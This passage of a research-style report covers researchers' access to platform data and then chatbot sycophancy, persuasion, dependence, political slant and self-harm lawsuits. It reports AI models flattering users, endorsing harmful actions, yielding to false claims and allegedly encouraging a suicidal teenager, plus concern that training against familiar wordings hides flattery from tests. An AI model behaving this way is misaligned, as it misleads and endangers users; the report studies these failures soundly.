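Researchers have achieved more with public data, though the platforms have made this difficult too. Scott and Seiling report that in 2025 X's application form had 11 required fields, Meta's had 53 questions, and researchers reported waiting over 200 days for some replies. TikTok's terms prohibited disclosing "aggregated data", which would rule out most quantitative research.

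X had the worst record. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports from the Commission's findings that X accepted only 4.7% of requests. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers, according to *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026). X had turned down researchers who could not prove that the data would serve only research on systemic risks. *Digital Services Act*, an article on the German site Netzpolitik, objects to this requirement because the same data can serve more than one purpose. The Commission also treated a wait of more than two months as undue delay, and held that eligible researchers may scrape public data without asking the platform first.

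In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply. X promised free access, faster vetting and terms that allow eligible researchers to scrape. X has six months to do this before an independent audit (The Brussels Times, *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*), so outsiders will not know until 2027 whether the plan worked. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had called the plan insufficient. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, suspects that X may only want to avoid daily penalties.

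Researchers have also sued for access. On 17 February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, access to public data until 30 June so that it could study risks to Hungary's election. The group had lost an earlier case about German elections because it waited too long to sue. The Berlin order may be the most useful result of Article 40 so far, because researchers got a ruling before the event they wanted to study.

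The Commission has moved more slowly on CrowdTangle. It opened its investigation into Meta in April 2024, partly because Meta planned to close the tool. On 30 November 2026 it accepted Meta's commitments on how users report illegal posts and appeal against moderation, but the part of the investigation about a real-time tool for monitoring elections was still open, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*.

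### Britain and the United States

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows the British government to create a scheme for researchers to access platform data, but the government has not created one and in September 2026 had yet to consult on how to use its powers, according to *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026). Boutopoulou was the lead author of a report for a taskforce of British researchers, regulators and funders. The report recommended clearer rules for scraping, simpler ways for users to donate their own data, and eventually an independent body through which researchers could obtain platforms' records. Scott and Seiling expected no British scheme before 2027, so researchers may have to evaluate the under-16 ban without those records, at least at first.

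Researchers in the United States have no general right of access to platform data. Senators from both parties have reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would create one. House Republicans portray the EU's law as censorship, and in January 2026 they published the Commission's decision against X as evidence. Marsh and Seiling reply that the data in that case were posts anyone could already see.

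American law on scraping is uncertain. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that scraping public pages probably does not break the main anti-hacking law, but a company can still sue for breach of its terms. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had used its data. A judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. The cost of a defence can deter researchers even when the lawsuit fails. An American researcher can apply for data under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, but only to study risks in the EU, so this route does not give access to data on American teenagers.

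### What each route can show

| Route | Examples | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Social Science One, Meta's 2020 experiments | Effects of changes to the feeds of very many users | Questions the company declines, and errors outsiders cannot check |
| Legal right | Article 40 | What platforms showed people, and the results of past tests | Anything the company never measured |
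| Independent collection | Scraping, donated data, browser extensions | What volunteers see, and how a different order affects them | Internal tests, and most use on phones |

The error in the Social Science One dataset showed that researchers need an independent check on data that companies supply. Stravato Emes cites analyses in which the companies' research tools left out about half of the content that Instagram's Explore feed showed users and a quarter of the videos in TikTok's main feed. Researchers can find such gaps by comparing the official data with data they scrape or volunteers collect, which is a good reason to keep scraping lawful even where official access is free.

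Data donated by users also have gaps. European users can request their records from a platform under data protection law and pass them to researchers, but TikTok's files list links and times without the videos. Once a link stops working, researchers can't tell what the user watched.

Even a complete log would not settle whether a platform harms people. It might show that a girl received forty videos about dieting in one evening, but not how she felt afterwards. A past A/B test could help answer that question if the company measured mood as well as clicks, or if researchers can survey the participants.

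Article 40 probably does not allow a regulator to order a new experiment, since a company can answer that the data do not exist. This limit matters most for network effects, which a platform could test by changing the ranking across one country and leaving it unchanged in a similar one. Researchers who want such a test still need the company's consent.

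## The GPT-4o sycophancy update of April 2025

Anyone with an account can read what a chat model writes, so outsiders can sometimes find a fault without company data. In the spring of 2025, users found sycophancy in an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after the first users received it.

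OpenAI published a short account of the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April 2025 and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from these two posts.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It did not announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle. Over the weekend, users posted examples of ChatGPT praising nearly anything they typed. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT wrote. OpenAI later wrote that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

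By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation starts. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called the first account "relatively thin". He was much happier with the second, which he compared to a good postmortem of a service outage.

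### Approval as a training signal

According to the longer account, OpenAI trains a chat model on examples of ideal answers and then, in reinforcement learning, scores its answers with several reward signals. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also thought users' ratings had probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

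Suppose a user asks whether to put all her savings into a friend's bar. With invented numbers, the primary signal is 0.7 for a candid answer and 0.5 for a flattering one, while the predicted user rating is 0.4 for the candid answer and 0.8 for the flattering one. The candid answer scores higher, 0.67 to 0.53, if ratings make up 10% of the total reward, but the flattering answer scores higher, 0.62 to 0.58, if they make up 40%. The order changes when the ratings' share passes one third. Training repeats such comparisons over many answers, so even a small advantage for flattery can make it a habit.

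Like engagement ranking, the update relied on a quick, plentiful signal as a proxy for the user's interest. OpenAI wrote in its first account that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Ishtiaque Ahmed, who sees the same addictive and personalised feedback loops in chatbots and social media.

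The update differs from feed ranking in several ways. A thumbs-up is a deliberate judgement, so it is closer to the stated preferences that Milli and colleagues collected on Twitter than to a click, although those preferences also favoured people's own side. The April update gave everyone the same changed model, whereas each user's feed is different. A chat model also writes the answer itself instead of selecting from other people's posts, so the developer is more directly responsible. Outsiders can't tell how much the new thumbs-up signal contributed, because OpenAI disclosed neither its weight nor what the primary signal consisted of.

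### Why OpenAI shipped it

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new model, which scored its answers to fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who chat with each new model before launch, said it "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none explicitly named, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI launched the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

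The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it measured approval, through ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the update had trained the model to win approval. A more flattering model would tend to do well on such a test.

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec discouraged it and researchers had been measuring it for about two years. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Perez and colleagues found that larger language models more often repeated the answer a user preferred, and Sharma and colleagues then studied the problem in five AI assistants. OpenAI had research on related behaviour, such as emotional reliance, but did not yet use it in launch decisions. The company therefore had more reason to suspect a problem than its testers' vague unease, though nothing in its account suggests that it had measured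 the update's sycophancy and ignored the result.

In the second account OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems of personality and behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good
- add sycophancy tests to its launch process
- let volunteers try some models before release
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations

In its first account, OpenAI had also said it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour. In Scharpf's terms, such feedback would add some input legitimacy to a product that people had so far judged by its results.

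### Why outsiders could argue the case so quickly

Users could see the evidence in ChatGPT's answers. They could post an answer and invite others to try the same prompt. Many had used the earlier version until that Thursday and could compare the new answers with their old conversations. Facebook users can't make these comparisons, because each sees a different feed and none can call up the feed that last month's formula would have given them.

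The size of the change also helped users notice it. Suppose the old version flattered users in 10% of its answers to a set of questions and the new one in 60%. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a tester would need only about ten answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rate had risen from 10% to 12%, the tester would need about 3,800 from each. Users can run the first test in an evening, but they will almost certainly never notice the second change.

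The update's critics also had an easier claim to prove than critics of social media did. They only had to show what ChatGPT wrote, because OpenAI's published rules already discouraged flattery. Proving that flattery harmed people's judgement or relationships would have drawn them into the same kind of slow dispute as the one between Haidt and Odgers.

Outsiders were less able to explain the fault. According to MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, Willison and the academic Ethan Mollick collected examples of the behavior and a system prompt change that may have caused it. OpenAI instead attributed the fault to training, which nobody outside the company could check.

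### What the rollback left in place

The rollback reversed a sudden increase in sycophancy, but the restored model was also somewhat sycophantic. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary on OpenAI's explanations, notes that people were already describing ChatGPT reinforcing delusions before the April update, though it gives only anecdotes and no rate.

OpenAI's own figures support the idea that the earlier model had a problem. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reported offline sycophancy scores, where lower is better, of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the GPT-5 version that reasons at length before answering. In early tests on real conversations, the standard GPT-5 model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. OpenAI called these measurements preliminary and did not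 give the rates, so a 69% fall could be from 10% of answers to about 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%.

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August, many users complained that they had lost a companion. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon said that GPT-4o would return. Complaints had thus pushed OpenAI back towards a more flattering model, four months after they had pushed it away from one. They are therefore an unreliable guard against milder sycophancy, which many people may like.

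OpenAI trained GPT-5 using a sycophancy score as a reward signal. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this a large short-term improvement but raises the concern that training against flattery users can recognise will eventually produce flattery they don't notice.

One later study gives this worry some support. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models, released over about four years, yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. Parikh worded each question in several ways and tested both options so that a model's own preference would cancel out. Compared with the neutral question "Is Luna the better choice?", older models tended to agree more often when asked "Luna is the better choice, right?", and newer ones less often. But when the user first wrote "I've settled on Luna", 105 of the 106 models agreed more often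 than with the neutral question, by 24 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026, agreed 28 points less than with the neutral question after "right?" and 48 points more after "I've settled on".

Parikh warns that if developers train against a familiar wording, a test that uses the same wording will make the problem look fixed. The study cannot show that this happened, and Parikh leaves the cause open. The result also depends on the neutral question. When it named both cats, newer models' resistance to "right?" mostly disappeared from the average. Agreeing that Luna is a good name for a cat harms nobody, so these results show a habit of agreement but provide little evidence about bad advice.

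Other researchers have tested models on questions where agreement would be wrong. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a mistaken user who argued with the tested model for up to 25 turns. In one set of 100 conversations, the user believed a false claim, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. In another set, the user took a stereotype for granted. The table shows how often each model ended up stating the user's view as true.

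| Model | False claim, within 5 turns | False claim, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The false-claim figures include the 2% to 8% of cases in which the model failed to give the correct position at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 was both a tested model and the judge, which may bias its own results, though a human who checked 100 verdicts agreed with 88 of them. Few people argue about one claim for 25 turns, so the five-turn figures are a better guide to ordinary use, and they are still high. Among models whose written reasoning the team could read, that reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the analysed turns in which the model gave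 way, so ignorance explains only some of the failures.

Advice on personal conflicts is probably closer to what people ask in private. A team led by Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky at Stanford tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, and published the results in *Science* in March 2026. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that the models sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 cases from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the user to be in the wrong. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful actions the team described, such as forging signatures. GPT-4o told someone who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins that their intention to clean up was commendable. A model may sometimes be right to disagree with Reddit's verdict, but 51% is a high rate of disagreement in the user's favour. Cheng and her colleagues also found that people preferred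 and trusted the models that took their side. They wrote, as quoted in ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*, that "the very feature that causes harm also drives engagement".

Sycophancy may also increase when developers change a model for other reasons. OpenAI intended the April update to give ChatGPT a more intuitive personality. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher report that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic (*Nature*, 2026, cited in *Pander Score*, 2026).

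### What developers publish now

OpenAI's published measurements have become less specific about sycophancy. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reported that an update made with help from more than 170 mental health experts had cut poor responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. But the safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), for the model that was ChatGPT's default that May, have no section on sycophancy. Neither does OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the report on the models that replaced it in August. Both reports cover emotional reliance and mental health, which overlap with sycophancy, but those tests would not detect a model that praises a bad business plan. OpenAI had promised to run sycophancy tests before launches but not to publish the scores, so it may still be keeping that promise.

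Anthropic publishes more about sycophancy. Its *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* includes sycophancy in the alignment assessment, and Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and encouraging delusions, according to a copy of its post, *Protecting well being of users*. Anthropic also reported that Claude Opus 4.7 scored similarly to earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models and better than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20, but its own expert testers found the model prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback" (*Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy*, 2026). Anthropic evaluates its own models in these comparisons, but it has released the testing tool, Petri, so others can repeat the test.

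Outsiders' tests may also differ from what most users experience. Parikh, for example, reached the models through services for software developers, whereas most people use an app, where the company may add its own instructions. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared the two routes using the same prompts on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models, and found that the route affects the result. To learn how often models flatter ordinary users, researchers would need a sample of real conversations, which OpenAI used for its GPT-5 figures but outsiders do not have.

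## Evidence on slower effects of chat models on opinions and dependence

A user can notice flattery in a single answer, but probably not a gradual change in their own opinions or friendships over a year of such answers. Researchers study these effects with experiments, as they did with social media feeds. Experiments on chat models are easier to start because researchers can choose a model and have volunteers use it without a company's help. However, most last only minutes, and very few follow up with participants months later.

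### Persuasion, and what remained after ten months

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. Between October 2025 and May 2026 the team, mostly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for a median of 14 minutes with an AI model or a person trying to change their mind, and then rated the proposal again. The control group discussed a non-political topic with a model. The table shows how much further each persuader moved participants' ratings than the control conversation did.

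| Persuader | Shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had paid time to prepare, and could win £1,000. The coached debaters tied with the models only when the researchers made the models write messages as short and as slow as a human's. At full speed a model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

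In September 2026 the team contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of them rated their proposals a second time, a median of ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. In the fourth experiment, on charity, a model raised donations out of a £1 bonus by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

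About 15% of the models' effect on opinions therefore survived. This seems reassuring for a single conversation, but many people talk to a chat model every day. Suppose that each month's conversations move someone by s points in the same direction, that a share r of any shift survives to the next month, and that the shifts add up. The total then settles at

long-run shift = s ÷ (1 − r)

If the effect decayed at a constant rate from 12.9 to 1.9 points over ten months, then r, the fraction that remains after each month, is about 0.83. The total effect of a half-point push every month would then level off at about 2.9 points, which is more than the 1.9 points that remained from a conversation designed to persuade. Nobody has tested whether repeated pushes add up like this. They may well not, since someone who has already heard the arguments has less to learn from hearing them again.

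Laboratory experiments probably overstate how much chat models persuade people in ordinary use. The researchers instructed the models to persuade, whereas most users ask for help with something else. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that few people outside a paid survey would sit through 14 minutes of such a conversation. In 2025 Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated that persuading a voter would cost a campaign $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with traditional methods, but that traditional methods were much easier to scale up.

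Some findings are benign. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that a conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute surveyed people in Britain after the 2024 general election and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for political information. In their follow-up experiments with 2,858 people, using a chatbot improved political knowledge as much as searching the internet did, and did not increase belief in false claims.

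### Writing and searching with a slanted model

A model may also influence someone who never asked for its opinion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The posts of those who used it leaned towards its side, as did their answers to a survey afterwards.

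Two later experiments by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, with 2,582 participants, produced the same kind of shift on other social issues. Most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased, and warning them made no difference. These experiments are arguably closer to everyday use than the persuasion experiments, because the effect does not depend on debating skill or a long conversation. But the researchers chose the slant and kept it consistent, and they measured opinions right after participants finished writing.

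Search engines now place model-written text above their results, where people read it without starting a conversation. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search pages about disputed issues, with or without an AI summary. People who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy views closer to its stance than the control group did. A summary at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than one in the middle, but placement made no such difference to intentions or policy support. The experiment tested a single exposure to an artificial page, and real users can scroll past a summary or click on a source that contradicts it.

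A smaller experiment, published by Fisher and colleagues in 2025, found that political slant had a similar effect. In it, 299 Americans discussed political topics and budget decisions with a liberal, conservative or neutral model. Participants moved towards the model's side even when it opposed their own party's. Those who knew more about AI seemed to move somewhat less.

Writing with a model may also change what readers believe about the writer. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes a set of studies of this effect. If millions of people polish their posts with the same few models, readers could misjudge what other people think, which would be a network effect.

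### Advice that takes the user's side

The Stanford team that found models siding with users against Reddit's verdicts also tested how such advice affects people. In the most realistic experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants discussed a past conflict of their own with a model over eight exchanges. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and another not to be sycophantic.

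After the conversation, people who had used the flattering version rated themselves about a quarter higher on being in the right and about a tenth lower on willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The researchers measured intentions but did not check whether anyone apologised. They also wrote the instructions that both versions followed, so the two versions may differ more than two products on sale do.

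Rathje and colleagues found a comparable effect on political views in three experiments with 3,285 people. Brief conversations with a flattering chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a disagreeable one made them less extreme and less certain. Participants preferred the flattering chatbot and considered it unbiased.

### Heavy use and loneliness

Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the best-known trial of dependence, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) and a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). They paid 981 people $100 each to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Questionnaires before and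 after the trial measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

People who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. Most headlines reported this result, but the researchers did not randomise the amount of use, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Comparisons of heavy and light users of social media have the same problem. The researchers adjusted for people's answers at the start of the study, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

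The randomised comparisons produced weaker and more mixed results. The voice versions at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones slightly increased loneliness but tended to lower dependence. The text and voice versions each had about 327 people, which gives a smallest detectable effect of about 0.22 SD by the simple sample-size formula. The trial could therefore easily miss effects as small as the ones in dispute for social media. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse for loneliness than not using it. Participants used ChatGPT for only about five minutes a day on average.

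Studies of companion chatbots, which play a friend or partner, have had mixed results. De Freitas and colleagues found that people felt less lonely after 15 minutes with an AI companion, about as much as after talking to another person, and that the benefit appeared again each day over a week. Kirk and colleagues ran longer trials with 3,532 people, some of whom talked for a month to models adjusted to seek a relationship with the user. These models increased signs of attachment but brought no detectable benefit to psychological or social health. Chatbots may well relieve loneliness for a few hours without reducing it over a month.

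### Audits of political slant

In the opinion experiments, researchers chose the models' slants. Whether the results matter for the public depends partly on how slanted commercial models are, which anyone can test by asking them questions.

In 2023 Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put about 1,500 questions from American opinion polls to nine language models and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. Answers from models trained on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthier Americans. In 2024 David Rozado gave 24 chat models 11 political orientation tests, and nearly all of them scored left of centre.

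Röttger and colleagues criticized this method of testing in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) because it forces a model to choose between fixed answers, which users rarely do. Models gave different answers when they could respond freely, and small changes in wording also affected their answers. A test score may therefore reflect the design of the test more than what a model would tell a student who asks for help with an essay on immigration.

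The same team then built a more realistic audit, IssueBench. They took nearly 4,000 ways people ask for writing help, such as "write a blog about", from records of real conversations. They combined these with 212 political issues, each worded neutrally, favourably and critically, to make about 2.5 million prompts. Models often took the same side of an issue across many prompts, and these leanings were strikingly similar across different companies' models. On the issues the team could compare with voters' opinions, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

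Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) instead asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived most models as leaning left, and asking the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. The study measures perceived slant, which matters for trust, but an accurate answer can look slanted if the facts favour one side, and users would not notice a slant they all share.

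Developers audit their own models. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed any sign of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political ones could be much higher. ChatGPT was also handling about 2.6 billion messages a day in mid-2025, and 0.01% of that is 260,000. In November 2025 Anthropic reported how often models even-handedly treated paired political requests, such as essays for and against the same policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for 94% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 97% and GPT-5 for 89%. Anthropic used its own model as the judge, but it published the method and the prompts.

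These audits establish reasonably well that many models lean left by American standards, though the measured size of the lean depends on the method. Nobody has yet followed ordinary users long enough to see whether a lean of this size changes their votes or opinions.

### Lawsuits over self-harm

Families of users have sued without waiting for such studies. The table gives the time from the product's public release to each of the main American cases.

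| Case | Product released | Filed | Time since release | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | September 2022 | October 2024 | 2 years 1 month | Settled |
| Raine v. OpenAI | November 2022 | August 2025 | 2 years 9 months | Pending |
| Florida v. OpenAI | November 2022 | June 2026 | 3 years 6 months | Pending |
| Eight other states v. OpenAI | November 2022 | October 2026 | 3 years 10 months | Just filed |

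Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after developing a deep relationship with chatbots on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. Garcia sued, alleging that the company lacked proper safeguards and did not respond adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her claims over design and warnings proceed, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

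Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling decided. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) takes it to mean that the chatbot counts as a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says that question is still open. The judge accepted the app as a product only for claims about its design, not the ideas its characters expressed, and only at an early stage of the case.

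No jury heard the case, because in January 2026 Garcia and four other families agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google, which had hired the founders (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The terms are not public. *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes the notice in which the parties asked the court to pause the case while they drafted the settlement documents. Character.AI had stopped allowing under-18s to hold open-ended conversations in the autumn of 2025.

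The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16 in April 2025, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, defective design and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and encouraged him. Their complaint centres on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released 15 months before the suit, so the delay is much shorter if counted from that model's release than from ChatGPT's.

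OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company argues that Raine broke its terms of service, that he told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts since the age of 11, and that the complaint quotes his chats selectively. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response disturbing and said Raine had used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI had programmed it to act. The full chat logs are under seal, so outsiders cannot judge whether either side quotes them fairly.

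A San Francisco court now handles Raine together with other cases (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). The court combined twelve cases in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and some of the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions. The cases are at an early stage, as the judge was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

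According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI on 14 October make a broader claim. They mainly accuse the company of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. They also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent.

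The transcripts in these cases show what a chatbot wrote to a person in distress, which usually can't be reconstructed for a social media feed, but they don't show what would have happened without the chatbot. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. About one in twenty American adults has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so many such conversations would take place even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. A chatbot may also talk some users out of suicide, and lawsuits wouldn't include those cases because the families have no reason to sue.

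### Who can see the conversations

Only the developer can tell how common these conversations are, since it alone has records of them at scale. Companies have published some useful figures from these records:

- For the companion paper to the MIT trial, OpenAI ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.
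- In September 2025 OpenAI and academic economists reported that 1.9% of a sample of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection.
- In June 2025 Anthropic put emotional support, advice and companionship at 2.9% of conversations with Claude.
- In January 2026 Anthropic's researchers reported on 1.5 million Claude conversations. In about 1 in 1,300 they saw a severe risk that the model was distorting the user's view of reality, and users tended to rate conversations with such risks more highly than others.

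These small shares still amount to large numbers of people. The shares also depend on how the company defines its categories and how accurate its classifiers are, and outsiders can't check either one against the original conversations. The figures cover what people wrote but rarely how they fared afterwards. A developer could learn much more by randomly giving some users a less flattering model for a year and surveying both groups, but no developer has published such a trial.

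Outside researchers have partial substitutes for the companies' chat logs. IssueBench tested models with millions of prompts, which shows how models answer but not what people ask. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere collected a million chats for the WildChat dataset by offering free access in exchange for consent to publish the conversations. People who accept such an offer are unlikely to use it for their most private problems. Users can also download and donate their ChatGPT histories, but those who volunteer may differ from those who don't.

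Courts can compel companies to hand over more data. In a copyright case, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to give news publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, but only lawyers and their experts may read them. In Europe, researchers may be able to request data on ChatGPT under Article 40, though it is uncertain how much access to private conversations this would give them.

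Privacy is a good reason for caution in sharing chat transcripts, but commercial owners face fewer obstacles than researchers. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. Its court papers, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), describe a "4-year lifespan as an active platform" and a large, engaged user base. The company's privacy policy allows it to disclose chat transcripts and voice recordings in connection with a sale, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

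## What the social media cases predict for AI developers, and where the comparison fails

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI about two years after the service opened, whereas the attorneys general sued Meta more than seven years after Instagram announced its ranked feed. AI developers may still be heading for a decade of delay like the one that writers attribute to social media, but the first years have not followed that pattern. The table sets out the main dates.

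| | Polarization (Facebook) | Teenagers (Instagram) | Sycophancy (GPT-4o update) | Opinions (chat models) | Dependence and self-harm (chat models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 2009 | March 2016 | April 2025 | Late 2022 | Late 2022 |
| Prominent warning | 2011 | 2017 | Within three days | 2023 | By October 2024 |
| Internal evidence | 2018 | 2019 | Before launch | 2025 | 2025 |
| Internal evidence public | 2020–21 | 2021 | Eight days after launch | 2025 | 2025 |
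| Independent experiment | 2018 | 2018 (adults), 2026 (teenagers) | 2025 | 2023 | By 2025 |
| Major lawsuit or government order | None | October 2023 | October 2026 | July 2025 | October 2024 |

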